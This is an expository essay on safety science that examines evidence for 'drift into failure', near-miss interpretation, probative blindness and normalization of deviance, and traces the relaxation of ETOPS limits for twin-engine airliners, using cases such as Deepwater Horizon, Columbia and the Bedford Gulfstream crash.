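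Coin tosses give a cleaner test because past guesses contain no information about the next toss. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants predicted five tosses and then chose a bet on the next five. They could take 25 cents for certain or 50 cents for at least one correct prediction, with the prize doubling for each further correct prediction required, up to $8 for all five. Betting on at least three correct has the highest average payoff, $1, whatever happened before. But in three experiments, people who had guessed well the first time chose riskier bets, with regression coefficients of 0.10 to 0.17 and p-values below 0.001. Another experiment, which recorded risk-taking only as a yes-or-no choice, did not detect the effect.

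Researchers outside Dillon and Tinsley's group have also found support for the finding about reputation. Dolan (2019), in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, describes a study in which Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey gave 142 pilots stories about flights that took off into doubtful weather. Each story began the same way for everyone, but the pilot either had an uneventful flight, strayed into cloud and managed to turn back, or strayed into cloud and crashed. Participants judged the pilot who turned back much as they judged the one who had no trouble, although the pilot who turned back may have needed far more luck. They thought the pilot who crashed had made worse decisions and taken more risk.

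Walmsley warned that his participants mostly flew small aircraft and had limited experience. PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* reports the same general bias, judging decisions by their results, among 60 pilots qualified to fly on instruments. *Alternative Facts in cognitive biases in visual pilots' weather-related decision making* (2017), a harsh critique of an earlier study by Walmsley and Gilbey, accused them of reading too much into significance tests. The critique predates the study of 142 pilots but is a reason to want larger replications.

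A near miss can make people complacent or prompt them to act, depending largely on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied both responses in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, using settings such as an approaching hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. Dillon's group explains on PreventionWeb that people who see a near miss as a sign of resilience do less to protect themselves next time, while those who notice how close they came to harm do more. For example, a homeowner whose house survives a hurricane may relax, but perhaps not if a tree landed a metre from the bedroom.

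Surveys of real experience are consistent with this. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter* surveyed agriculture students in Ireland, 106 of whom had had a close call on a farm in the past year. Between 78% and 91% of those 106, depending on the hazard, reported a higher perceived risk. The survey cannot show that the close calls raised their perceived risk, since students who do more dangerous work may both have more close calls and perceive more risk.

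Organisations can also learn from near misses. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports research by Peter Madsen with Dillon and Tinsley that found airlines do so to some extent. But an organisation first has to recognise an event as a near miss. Madsen also studied two decades of anomalies on NASA's unmanned flights, and according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), staff were less likely to report near misses when NASA emphasised safety less. If the same is true elsewhere, organisations get fewer warnings when they are paying less attention to safety and most need them.

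### Checks that cannot reveal danger

Most organisations that run dangerous processes inspect, test and review them as well as relying on their accident record. Rae and Alexander argue that this work can also create false confidence. They use the term "probative blindness" for activities that give people confidence in safety out of proportion to what they learn from them about real problems. The term does not cover a test that nobody carried out, or one that revealed a danger nobody acted on.

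Two Boeing 787 batteries failed within nine days of each other in January 2013. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had scanned every battery for debris and wrinkles inside the cells, and rejected fewer than 1%. Investigators later found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show either defect, so passing the scan was no evidence that a battery was free of them.

The aircraft's safety assessment estimated that a battery cell would give off smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this from experience would take about 30 billion trouble-free hours, so the figure had to come from analysis. The analysis assumed that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the next. GS Yuasa based this on a single documented test, in which it drove a nail through a cell. It also had more than 14,000 similar cells in service, none of which had overheated uncontrollably.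 The subcontractor Thales used GS Yuasa's conclusion, Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the FAA reviewed Boeing's. Each review made the assumption look better supported without testing it. Both failures came within the first 52,000 flight hours.

Before Columbia's last flight, a NASA report gave a similarly reassuring estimate of a 99% chance that no foam would break off a particular area of the fuel tank. The calculation left out several known losses from the left side, averaged the left side with the right, and counted flights with no record of the foam's condition as flights without a loss. A later review estimated a 10% chance of losing the left-hand piece on any given flight.

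A test that can reveal danger can still fail to do so if people repeat it until they get a result they accept. In April 2010 the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon tested whether the cement at the bottom of an oil well was holding. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe and watched whether it rose again, which would mean the well was leaking. Three attempts gave bad results. The crew attributed these to a "bladder effect", in which the surrounding fluid squeezed the pipe, and then ran the test through a different line. The pressure there stayed low and they accepted the result, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high.

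Suppose a test misses a leaking well 10% of the time. If the crew can run it up to four times and stop at the first result that shows no leak, and the attempts are independent, they will pass a leaking well 34% of the time. They will also feel more confident than after one test, because they think they have been thorough.

Rae and Alexander suggest that a strong prior belief in safety leads people to blame the test when a result is bad. They offer this as a hypothesis, since they chose four well-documented disasters and did not compare them with projects that ended well. They look for activities that left an organisation's beliefs unchanged, but a good test of a safe system may do that too. A stricter standard is whether the result would have been different if the danger had been there, and the scanners fail it.

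On the day the Deepwater Horizon well blew out, killing 11 people, a ceremony aboard the rig marked seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. That injury record would have been the same whether or not the well's cement was sound, so it was not evidence that the well was safe.

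## Whether drift can be measured before an accident

Rasmussen, Vaughan, Snook and Dekker drew their main cases from disasters, so they knew how each history ended before they wrote it. Suppose the haulage firm makes 40 changes to its work in ten years, 20 that reduce the safety margin and 20 that increase it. If a lorry then crashes, an investigator looking for causes will list the 20 reductions in order of date and leave out the 20 increases, because they do not help to explain the crash. The list will look like steady movement toward the crash.

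Dekker's figures for the Alaska jackscrew have a similar gap. They omit the one time the airline shortened the greasing interval, in 1987, probably because he misunderstood the schedule.

### What accident histories cannot show

Even an accurate history of a crash leaves out the firms that did not have one. Suppose 800 of 1,000 haulage firms relaxed their vehicle checks over ten years. If relaxing the checks made no difference and 2% of all the firms had a fatal crash, 16 of the 20 crashes would be at firms with relaxed checks. If relaxing them tripled the risk, from 1% to 3%, 24 of the 26 crashes would be at those firms. In either case, an investigator who studied only the crashes would find relaxed checks at most of the firms involved, and could easily blame the relaxed checks even if they had made no difference.

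Rasmussen's point that an investigator who looks for a broken rule will find one also applies to gradual relaxation. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011), in *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety*, add that the more serious an event is, the less people like to think that chance caused it. They also observe that safety theories often survive accidents because people explain the accidents afterwards in a way that fits the theory.

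A few accidents can easily suggest a pattern. *Organisational Amnesia* (Berman and Wright, 2015) lists BP's accidents at Grangemouth, Texas City and Deepwater Horizon, and raises the possibility of a seven-year cycle of accident, improvement and decline. But the Texas City explosion (2005) and the Deepwater Horizon blowout (2010) were only five years apart.

A related objection is that nobody can locate the safety boundary until someone crosses it. If the only evidence that a firm was close to the boundary is that it later had an accident, then its closeness cannot explain the accident. This problem is serious for a whole hospital or airline, but less so for a single component. The jackscrew had a written wear limit long before Flight 261 crashed, and mechanics could measure how close the nut was to that limit.

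Critics can also object that the theory cannot predict accidents if it fits every one of them. Dekker's account of drift emphasises small steps, yet the largest increase in the Alaska case was a single jump in the manufacturer's recommended interval. Rasmussen's account depends on pressure to save money and effort, but Snook found a similar pattern in a military operation that was not trying to make a profit. If drift includes both sudden and gradual changes, with or without cost pressure, it is hard to think of an accident that the theory would exclude.

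Defenders can reply that some of the evidence predates the accident. An FAA supervisor warned about staff shortages in a memo 11 weeks before Flight 261 crashed, so hindsight did not shape what he wrote. But investigators found the memo because they were looking into the crash, and supervisors at offices responsible for safe airlines may have written similar ones.

The theory also shouldn't be expected to predict the date of an accident. A geologist can be right that a cliff is eroding without knowing when the house on top will fall. But the geologist can measure the cliff every year, and will be wrong if it stops retreating. To make a claim about drift that can be tested in the same way, researchers have to measure working practice before anything goes wrong.

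### The critics of safety science

Few of the critics address drift directly. Stoop does in *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018), where he calls it a "mystifying construct". He argues that explanations based on drift assume that someone departed from a predefined, optimal decision. He also criticises them for disregarding engineering design principles and the economic reasons for optimisation.

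Dekker insists that the decisions were locally rational, so the first charge does not fit him. Nor does the charge about economics fit Rasmussen, who made cost one of his two gradients. The point about design is stronger. The longer maintenance intervals would have been much less dangerous if the jackscrew had had an independent backup, and a history that concentrates on the intervals can distract from the lack of one.

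Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, criticise the whole field. They use the philosopher Imre Lakatos's standard that a line of research makes progress only if it predicts things that rival theories and common sense do not, and some of those predictions come true. They argue that safety theorists seldom turn their ideas into testable models, and that accidents are too rare and too open to interpretation to settle disputes. They want researchers to observe ordinary work instead.

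Rae and colleagues cite Dekker in support of their view that nobody can tell what was unusual about an accident by studying only that accident. They do not single out drift, but it is still hard for drift to meet their standard. The prediction that firms cut corners when money is short gives the theory little support, because anyone would have predicted it. A more distinctive prediction is that overlapping protections decay faster than single ones, because people rely on the others. Rasmussen's accident cases do not test this prediction.

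*The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020) criticises several newer schools of safety thought, including Dekker's "Safety Differently". These schools all focus on what people do well rather than on preventing errors and injuries. Cooper describes their main ideas as untested propositions and says no peer-reviewed evidence shows whether they are valid. His criticism concerns their advice on managing safety, not drift.

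One of the propositions Cooper lists, that serious accidents follow long periods without an accident, is closely related to drift, though. Serious accidents are rare, so nearly all of them would follow a long quiet period even if drift never happened.

### A new rule on an anaesthesia ward

Two anaesthetists at the Percy military teaching hospital in France studied what happened to a safety rule over a year, without waiting for an accident. In 2004 their chief began requiring doctors to record three things in a patient's file on the day before surgery: the drugs for starting the anaesthesia, the method for maintaining it and the method for controlling the patient's airway. The doctor who visited the patient that day was not always the one in the operating theatre, so a written plan might prevent mistakes.

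The investigators examined the files of 717 patients from four periods: before the rule, immediately after it, and six months and a year later. The rest of the staff did not know about the study, and nobody reminded them of the rule.

Many doctors already wrote down part of their plans, so average compliance was 62% before the rule. It rose to 78% immediately afterwards. At six months it was slightly lower, but the difference could have been due to chance. Compliance then fell sharply. After a year, doctors recorded the starting drugs only a little more often than before the rule.

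Throughout the study, compliance was lower for unscheduled operations and higher for the first operation of the day, which was usually the most complex. After a year it was also lower for Monday operations, for which one anaesthetist had to visit all the patients on Sunday while also dealing with emergencies. The Monday difference was not significant when the rule was new, which suggests that work pressure contributed to the decline.

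The staff also gave reasons that were not mainly about saving effort. One doctor insisted on making an independent judgement instead of following a colleague's plan, and a nurse objected to being told to "become a syringe shooter".

The investigators overstated their result when they concluded that it confirmed the predictions of a model that *Violations and migrations in health care* (Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues, 2006) had adapted from Rasmussen's. Compliance fell back toward its old level, not below it, so the doctors may simply have returned to their old habits. The study also had no comparison ward where staff received reminders or had less work.

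The result also depends on very few people. The investigators tracked four doctors individually. Three improved when the rule came in, but two of them had slipped back by the end of the year. The third was still complying very well. The fourth never took much notice of the rule. The investigators found no harm to patients connected with it, so the study provides no evidence about accidents.

### Pilots' checks before take-off

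On 31 May 2014 a Gulfstream business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had tried to take off with the gust lock on, a device that holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked. If they had moved the controls through their full range beforehand, as the checklist required, they would have noticed that the lock was on. The NTSB found from recorded data that they had not done a complete check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs in the aircraft.

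The NTSB thought the pilots had grown complacent over several years of flying almost exclusively with each other, but there is little evidence that the change was gradual. Another pilot, who had flown with the captain two or three times several years earlier, remembered him doing a complete check before every flight. By the time of the 175 recorded take-offs, skipping the complete check was already a habit.

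*Bad Habits* (Werfelman, 2016) reports that the NTSB believed "procedural drift", a growing mismatch between written guidance and practice, had probably affected the crew. Investigators found no colleagues who could explain why the pilots skipped the check, so there was little evidence that the pilots did it to save time or effort.

The aircraft's operator had passed a safety audit in 2012, but the auditors did not watch the crew fly. The chief pilot, who was responsible for making sure pilots followed procedures, was one of the two pilots on the Bedford flight. Data from the aircraft's recorder could have revealed the habit at any time, but the operator had no programme for analysing it.

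The NTSB then asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out how common incomplete checks were. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews did only part of the check on 15.62% of flights and none of it on 2.03%. The combined monthly rate varied between 13.35% and 21.99%, with no steady rise.

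In January 2013, 17.65% of flights had a partial check or no check at all, almost exactly the three-year average of 17.66%. That month had the lowest rate of partial checks, 11.36%, but the highest rate of flights with no check, 6.29%. Someone who compared only partial checks in that month and in August 2015, when they peaked at 19.61%, could mistake the difference for drift.

The Bedford crash may have made some crews more careful for a while. The share of flights with no check fell from an average of 2.80% before the crash to 1.47% after it. It reached a low of 0.91% in October 2014 but was back to about 2% by the end of 2015. This fits Cook and Rasmussen's expectation that the accepted limit tightens suddenly after a well-publicised accident and then loosens gradually. But partial checks were far more common, and their rate did not change significantly after the crash.

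The data have two important gaps. The sample came from the unusual minority of business aircraft operators, about 1%, that had a programme to monitor flight data, and crews who know that someone may examine their flights are probably more careful than most. The figures also begin in 2013, so if checks had become less thorough during the previous decade and then levelled off, the NBAA team would have seen only the later, stable period.

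Airline crews also depart from procedures. Werfelman reports that they did so intentionally at least once on 49% of the more than 20,000 flights observed in a programme between 1996 and 2013. Crashes are vastly rarer, so most such departures cannot be very dangerous by themselves.

### Thirty-three papers on normalization of deviance

Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, searched four databases for research on Vaughan's idea in high-risk industries. They found 147 different papers and kept 33. Recurring themes included production pressure, organisational culture and the absence of bad consequences.

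The 33 papers in the review are better evidence of how researchers use the concept than of how often the process occurs. The reviewers left out papers that discussed only the space shuttle disasters, which helps to show how far the idea has spread. But they searched for terms such as "normalization of deviance", which researchers who studied an organisation and found nothing of the kind would have had little reason to use. Most of the literature was also conceptual, so the reviewers did not use a formal tool to assess its quality.

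Sedlar and colleagues also describe a study that counted the anomalies NASA staff reported on each shuttle mission. The counts fell over time before both the Challenger and Columbia disasters. The study's researchers thought staff had probably come to regard some anomalies as normal and stopped reporting them. But reports would also fall if engineers were fixing the problems. To find out which explanation was right, someone would have to inspect the returned shuttles and compare the damage with the reports.

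### Indicators for practical drift

Recent work on aviation safety tries to give operators a way to track drift. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) defines practical drift as a departure from the level of risk approved before a system went into service. Snook instead used the term for the separation of practice from written procedure, which does not always add risk. Operators can also add risk while following every procedure.

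Denney and Pai give the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, using cameras and a neural network to find the centreline. The main danger is that it runs off the side. Several protections reduce the risk, including emergency brakes and a backup for when the camera system fails. To use the runway more intensively in good weather, operators might let the aircraft stray further from the centreline before a protection activates. If nothing goes wrong, they could relax another protection in the same way. Denney and Pai propose setting a target for each protection in advance and counting how often it fails in service.

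Counting only final outcomes, such as runway overruns, would not be a reliable way to detect drift. In one example, an operator allows no more than one runway overrun in a million taxi operations. If the true rate is exactly one in a million, there is a 26% chance of two or more overruns in a million operations, which would be a false alarm. If the rate has doubled, there is a 41% chance of one or none, and the operator would miss the change.

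Individual protections fail more often than accidents occur, so their failures are easier to track. Suppose the target for emergency brakes is at most one failure in 100 tests, and the operator investigates if they fail more than 15 times in 1,000 tests. Brakes that exactly meet the target would trigger an investigation about 5% of the time, and brakes that fail twice as often would trigger one about 85% of the time.

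Denney and Pai's example is an illustration and includes no records from working airports. People can also change their behaviour to improve an indicator. In Berman and Wright's example, a plant counts how often maintenance staff have to repeat a repair, and staff can keep the number low by leaving the job open until they are sure the repair has worked. Berman and Wright also suggest looking for informal workarounds, such as an unwritten extra check that workers have learned to make. These workarounds show that practice has changed, although some make the work safer.

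### Three claims about drift

The theory of drift combines three claims: that practice departs from the rules over time, that pressure to save money and effort drives the departure, and that the departure makes accidents more likely. The field studies provide much more evidence for some of these than for others.

| Evidence | Change over time | Effect of pressure | Effect on accident rates |
|---|---|---|---|
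| Percy anaesthesia ward | Compliance rose, then fell within a year | Lower for unscheduled and, later, Monday operations | Not measured |
| Bedford crew | One pilot's memory of earlier flights | Not measured | One accident, with no comparison |
| NBAA flight data | No steady trend in three years | Not measured | Not measured |
| Airline observations | No trend reported | Not measured | Not measured |

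Recorders, observers and patient files provide strong evidence that people regularly depart from written rules, and most of it does not depend on an accident having happened. There is only moderate evidence that departures grow over time. Compliance fell at Percy, but the fall stopped near the old level, and the NBAA data showed no steady fall. Practice may often change for a while and then settle, which would fit a model with opposing pressures but not one of continuous movement toward the boundary.

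The evidence that cost and effort drive the change is limited, and the best of it is the Monday result at Percy. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* describes a survey at two highly regarded children's hospitals, where staff reported more violations of medication procedures in emergencies than in routine work. That supports a link with pressure, but the survey relied on self-reports and did not follow staff over time. Staff in an emergency may also break a rule to help the patient rather than to save effort. Simulations show that cost pressure could produce drift, but the modellers built that pressure in.

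There is little direct evidence that drift generally raises accident risk. None of the field studies compared accident rates between organisations that had drifted and those that had not. The physical evidence in individual cases can still be very good, and nobody doubts that a worn nut brought down Flight 261 or that a full check would have revealed the gust lock at Bedford.

Counting violations does not measure drift. Amalberti and colleagues point out that violations can accompany a high level of safety, because people can break rules only where rules exist. A hospital that introduces 50 useful rules may become safer and record more violations in the same year. They also argue that most violations involve practices with limited safety consequences. The Percy investigators cite an earlier finding that only 6% of aircrews' intentional departures from procedure affected the flight.

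### What a fair test would need

Researchers could improve on the Percy study by introducing the same rule in 20 hospital wards and following all of them for several years. They would have to decide beforehand what counts as compliance and how large a fall would count as drift. Otherwise they could choose whichever measure had moved in the expected direction, as someone could with the partial checks in the NBAA data. They would also need several measurements from before the rule to tell whether compliance had returned to its earlier level or fallen below it.

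The wards should differ in workload, and the researchers should measure workload separately from compliance. If compliance fell just as fast on quiet wards as on busy ones, that would be evidence against the explanation based on cost and effort. The researchers could also choose half the wards at random to receive monthly reminders. If the reminders made no difference, that would count against Rasmussen's idea that safety campaigns act as a counter-gradient.

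The researchers would have to keep every ward in the study, including those where practice became stricter and those that relaxed step by step and stayed safe. Wards that relax their checks and later restore them are especially useful. If such a ward misses more mistakes after relaxing the checks and catches them again after restoring them, other differences between wards are a less likely explanation. At Percy, the investigators stopped after a year, so they could not see whether compliance would recover.

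Showing an effect on accidents is much harder. Suppose one in 100 haulage firms with strict vehicle checks has a serious crash each year, and relaxed checks double that risk. Researchers would have to follow about 235 firms with strict checks and 235 with relaxed ones for ten years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Researchers would need far fewer observations to study the protections themselves. If relaxed checks raise the share of dangerous faults that drivers miss from 10% to 20%, about 200 planted faults in each group would give the same chance of detecting the increase. To estimate the effect on crashes, they would then have to work out how often the mechanic and the cab sensor catch what the drivers miss. They should test the three protections together as well as separately, because the mechanic may miss the same well-hidden faults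 as the drivers.

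## What can hold an organisation away from the boundary

In his 1997 paper, Rasmussen compared three ways of keeping work inside the safety boundary: widening the safety margin, running safety campaigns, and making the boundary visible to the people who work near it. He thought making the boundary visible was the most promising, because people would probably use up a wider margin and campaigns would work only while they lasted.

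### Wider margins and risk compensation

Whoever controls the equipment can widen the margin, for example by fitting better brakes. But people may respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which is known as risk compensation. Rasmussen's main example was anti-lock brakes, which stop a car's wheels from locking so the driver can steer while braking hard. Without giving figures, he cited 1986 research by Aschenbrenner and colleagues as showing that drivers had compensated for these brakes, and a 1989 study by Ekner as showing the same for separate bicycle paths.

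Suppose new brakes shorten the braking distance of the haulage firm's lorries by 20%. Braking distance increases with the square of speed, so a driver who goes about 12% faster has the same braking distance as before, and any crash at that speed involves 25% more energy. If the driver goes 5% faster, the braking distance is still 12% shorter than before.

The theory of risk homeostasis, which Rasmussen attributes to Wilde, holds that people adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they perceive stable. On this theory, the driver would use up the full 20%. Rasmussen thought that drivers respond to how the vehicle handles, not to risk itself. If he was right, drivers should compensate for improvements they can feel, such as better brakes, but not for a stronger cargo tank. Woods and Cook (1999), in *Characteristics of Patient Safety*, add that people's perceptions of risk are only partly accurate.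 If so, their adjustments would exactly cancel each improvement only by coincidence.

The arrival of jet airliners is evidence against the idea that people fully offset safety improvements by taking more risk. Jets flew higher and faster than propeller aircraft, and some people expected more accidents. DeSantis (2013), in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, describes one expert who predicted 10,000 deaths a year by the end of the century, assuming that the accident rate would stay the same as traffic grew. But the rate fell as the number of jet flights rose. Airlines used some of the benefit of better engines to fly faster, and flying still became safer. This was not a controlled comparison, and pilots may adapt differently from car drivers.

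Rasmussen also warned that a wider margin can make matters worse if it leaves people less chance to recover. If the old brakes faded gradually and the new ones fail all at once, a driver who has sped up gets less warning. The firm therefore needs to measure both how fast its drivers go after the change and how quickly the lorries can stop.

### Campaigns that cannot stop

A safety campaign, like the counter-gradient in the random-walk calculation, works only while it offsets the everyday pressures of the job, so managers have to keep it going. For this reason, Rasmussen wrote that the struggle for a good safety culture "will never end".

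The haulage firm's manager has to know whether practice is slipping. Counting the drivers who attend the safety talk doesn't measure how long they spend checking brakes. The pressures that the campaign is meant to counter also give him a reason to cut it.

Rasmussen acknowledged that this approach had already made industry much safer, but he doubted that more of it would achieve much. He thought further progress would require changing the conditions that shape behaviour in a particular workplace. For example, if the firm pays drivers by the delivery, it could also pay them for the 20 minutes they spend on the brake check. They would then have less reason to skip it, and the manager would have less need to remind them.

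### Making the boundary visible

If the haulage firm sets a load limit far inside the safety boundary, marginal creep is likely. Drivers can't tell from the limit where the danger begins, so nobody can predict how far each of them will exceed it.

If the firm instead fits a gauge that shows brake temperature and marks the point at which the brakes begin to fade, drivers can carry more and pull over when the needle nears that point. Rasmussen argued that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a very large margin, because such margins "are likely to deteriorate in unpredictable ways under pressure". It may also be more efficient, which gives managers a reason to support it.

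Rasmussen also wanted people to practise near the boundary. Lorry drivers could take a loaded vehicle to an empty test track, heat the brakes until they start to fade, and learn how that feels and how to recover. He cited research on US Navy aircraft carriers, which found that constant learning helped to explain their high reliability. To the researchers' surprise, rapid staff turnover helped, presumably because crews were always training newcomers.

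Engineers first have to find the boundary, which is easier for some hazards than for others. In power stations and chemical plants, they can use predictive risk analysis to identify the conditions for safe operation. Rasmussen considered this an unsolved research problem for less structured work, such as running a hospital. The boundary can also move as equipment wears, so a gauge that shows how close a vehicle is to the boundary, for example, has to reflect the current state of its brakes.

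Cost pressure can lead an organisation to treat a visible limit as a target. If brakes begin to fade at 400°C and the dispatcher plans routes that normally heat them to 395°C, a slightly heavier load or a hot day will take some lorries over the limit. Working close to the boundary is therefore safe only if the variation is small and drivers have time to recover. Cost pressure can also reduce practice, because drivers make no deliveries while they are on the test track.

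### Writing down the assumptions

Rasmussen noted that once the authorities accept a plant on the basis of a risk analysis, the assumptions in that analysis become requirements for running the plant, so engineers have to state them explicitly. Nancy Leveson developed a similar idea into a method for finding leading indicators, which are signs that risk is increasing that appear before an accident. In *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, she defines a leading indicator as a warning that an assumption is becoming less secure.

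A presentation on the method from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) divides it into four steps. The organisation identifies its vulnerabilities, lists the existing controls and the assumptions behind them, develops indicators, and plans what to do if an indicator changes. An assumption may have been wrong from the start or may have become wrong as the organisation or its environment changed. The haulage firm's list might include these:

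| Assumption | Sign that it no longer holds | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers spend 20 minutes on the vehicle check | Lorries leave less than 20 minutes after drivers arrive | The manager watches the checks that week |
| The mechanic inspects every lorry weekly | A lorry goes eight days without an inspection | The lorry stays in the yard |
| Brake pads last a year | A pad wears out in nine months | The mechanic inspects the whole fleet |

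Comparing measurements with earlier assumptions can reveal a problem before anything exceeds a limit. When Alaska Airlines measured the jackscrew nut in 1997, the wear was still just within the limit but well above what the assumed wear rate predicted. Anyone who compared the two would have had a reason to shorten the interval before the next check.

Designers have to write the list of assumptions, because the people who run the equipment often don't know what the designers took for granted. Operators then have to collect information about whether the assumptions still hold, and somebody with authority has to act on it. A manager under cost pressure may find it easier to change the assumed length of a check from 20 minutes to 15 than to restore the 20-minute check. A written record at least makes that change visible. The method's main weakness is that nobody can list an assumption they don't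 know they are making.

### Giving up production early

David Woods distinguishes acute goals, such as making today's deliveries, from chronic ones, such as safety. Woods argues that as pressure increases, people first give up work that serves the chronic goals, so the safety margin shrinks. The International Association of Wildland Fire's *Success and Sacrificing Decisions in the Field* gives the example of a road crew whose traffic-control team was more than two hours late. The crew was due at another site, and the boss agreed when they asked to run across the road to remove some tape while cars were still approaching.

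Researchers who study organisational resilience want organisations to be able to make the opposite choice and give up some production before anyone is certain of danger. They call this a sacrifice decision too.

Suppose the haulage firm has a 2% chance of a £2 million crash on each icy day that its 20 lorries go out. Keeping them all in the yard costs £14,000 a day. Over 100 icy days, that would cost £1.4 million and prevent an average of two crashes, which would have cost £4 million. But on about 98 of those days there would have been no crash anyway. Customers complain every day the lorries stay in, and the manager never finds out on which days this prevented a crash.

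Someone needs the authority to stop work and protection from blame when the stop looks unnecessary. *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* suggests watching for overconfidence in past results, neglect of minority opinions, and production demands that outweigh long-term safety concerns. These signs are useful but hard to measure, and overconfident managers are unlikely to recognise their own overconfidence.

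A rule agreed in advance can help. If the firm decides in summer that no lorry will use the hill when the road is below freezing, the manager doesn't have to prove on a January morning that a crash is likely. The engineers who wanted to delay Challenger had no such rule, and their managers expected them to prove the danger. But the rule can weaken if the firm keeps granting exceptions for important customers.

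### How twin-engine airliners moved farther from airports

Since the 1970s, regulators have repeatedly relaxed a safety limit for twin-engine airliners under commercial pressure, and the safety record has remained strong. In 1953 American rules barred aircraft with two or three engines from routes that took them more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at their speed with one engine stopped. Piston engines of the period failed about once every 4,000 hours.

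Jet engines were much more reliable, and airlines wanted to fly long routes with two engines because two burned less fuel than three or four. Regulators exempted three-engine jets in 1964 and in 1977 allowed some twin-engine flights to the Caribbean to fly up to 75 minutes from an airport. The exceptions for twins later became known as ETOPS, which now stands for "extended operations".

In 1980 Boeing asked the FAA for a longer limit. FAA head Lynn Helms replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he allowed twin-engine aircraft on long ocean routes. He was mainly concerned about whether one engine could keep the aircraft flying while also powering essential systems, such as ice protection. In response, Boeing added a fourth source of electrical power to its 767 and improved fire protection in the cargo hold. The FAA set conditions for 120-minute diversions in June 1985 and 180-minute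 diversions in December 1988. The 2007 rules allowed even longer diversions, and SKYbrary's *Extended Range Operations* gives the engine shutdown rate they require.

| Year | Permitted time from an airport | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Calculated rate of double failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 60 minutes | About 0.25 (actual rate) | 1 in 8 million hours |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | At most 0.05 | 1 in 100 million hours |
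| 1988 | 180 minutes | At most 0.02 | 1 in 420 million hours |
| 2007 | 240 minutes, on some routes | Below 0.01 | 1 in 1.25 billion hours |

The last column assumes that the engines fail independently and that the aircraft is always as far from an airport as the rule allows. At the 1985 limit, each engine stops once in 20,000 hours, so one of the two stops about once in 10,000 hours. The chance that the other then stops during a two-hour diversion is also 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two shows that both engines would stop about once in 100 million hours.

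Between 1985 and 1988, the stricter engine standard cut the calculated risk by 84%. The longer diversion offset part of that reduction, leaving a net reduction of 76%. Regulators would have had to permit diversions of 12.5 hours to cancel out the reduction entirely.

By the 3/n rule, it would take about 300 million hours without a double failure to show directly that such failures happen less than once in 100 million hours. The FAA instead counted shutdowns of single engines, which are far more common. It normally required 250,000 hours of worldwide experience with a particular combination of aircraft and engine. An engine with a true shutdown rate of 0.05 per 1,000 hours would have only about a 1.5% chance of meeting the 180-minute standard over that many hours.

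The airline needed separate approval, which for 120-minute flights required a year's experience with the same combination of aircraft and engine, and for 180 minutes another year at 120. The FAA later let airlines replace this experience with tests and other evidence. Boeing's 777 received approval for 180 minutes before it entered service in 1995, after a test programme that included eight three-hour diversions on one engine. European regulators were more cautious and would initially allow only 120 minutes. United Airlines, the first to fly the 777, also kept to 120 minutes, below its permitted limit, for the first few months to satisfy its pilots' union, although no one had found a fault.

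The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) explains how the later rules discourage airlines from using a longer limit just because it exists. Airlines must plan to stay within 180 minutes of an airport where possible, and most longer approvals for twin-engine aircraft apply only to particular regions. According to Boeing (2018), an airline needs two years' operating experience, including at least one year at 240 minutes, to get approval for more than 240 minutes.

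Engines also had to keep meeting the shutdown standard after approval. The FAA reviewed their reliability periodically, and more often for 180-minute flights than for 120-minute ones. For the 777, the manufacturer had to report new problems promptly. If fixing a problem required a major redesign, the FAA could delay approval or grant a shorter diversion time. These conditions let the FAA tighten the limit as well as relax it.

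However, a shutdown rate can mislead when an engine is new. After four months in service, one engine on the Airbus A320 had a rate of 0.14 per 1,000 hours, seven times the 180-minute limit. But the engine had only two shutdowns in its first two years, and the rate later fell below 0.02. A regulator who acted automatically on the early figure would have penalised a reliable engine.

Airlines also had a financial reason to keep engines reliable. At a seminar in 1991, airline staff put the average cost of an engine shutdown in flight at $850,000, while an industry study estimated an airline's average annual profit per aircraft at about $639,000. Airlines with more reliable engines also gained access to shorter routes. Cost pressure therefore moved maintenance away from the safety boundary, although the wish for direct routes also took aircraft farther from airports.

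### Why the ETOPS history is not simply drift

If a twin-engine airliner had crashed into the Atlantic after losing both engines, an investigator could have described the same history as drift. The permitted diversion time had grown in steps to several times its original length, and manufacturers had pressed for each increase. In January 1988, three 767s diverted within four days because of engine trouble. The next month, a new FAA head announced that the agency would speed up its decision on 180-minute diversions.

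The FAA had also commissioned a critical report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), completed in April 1987. According to the report, the limit assumed still air, but a headwind could make a diversion at least 20% longer. A 120-minute diversion could then take 144 minutes, while the cargo hold's fire protection might last only slightly more than 120. When the pilots' union asked to see the report, the FAA initially resisted, then released it a year later.

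DeSantis gives other reasons for caution. In July 1983 an Air Canada 767 lost both engines because the crew had converted units incorrectly and taken off with half the fuel they needed. The following month, the pilots of a United Airlines 767 shut down both overheating engines, then restarted them. Both aircraft landed safely. The calculated rates of double failure leave out shared causes like these. Boeing pointed out that a third or fourth engine would not help an aircraft that had run out of fuel, but that supports the twin-engine design, not the calculation.

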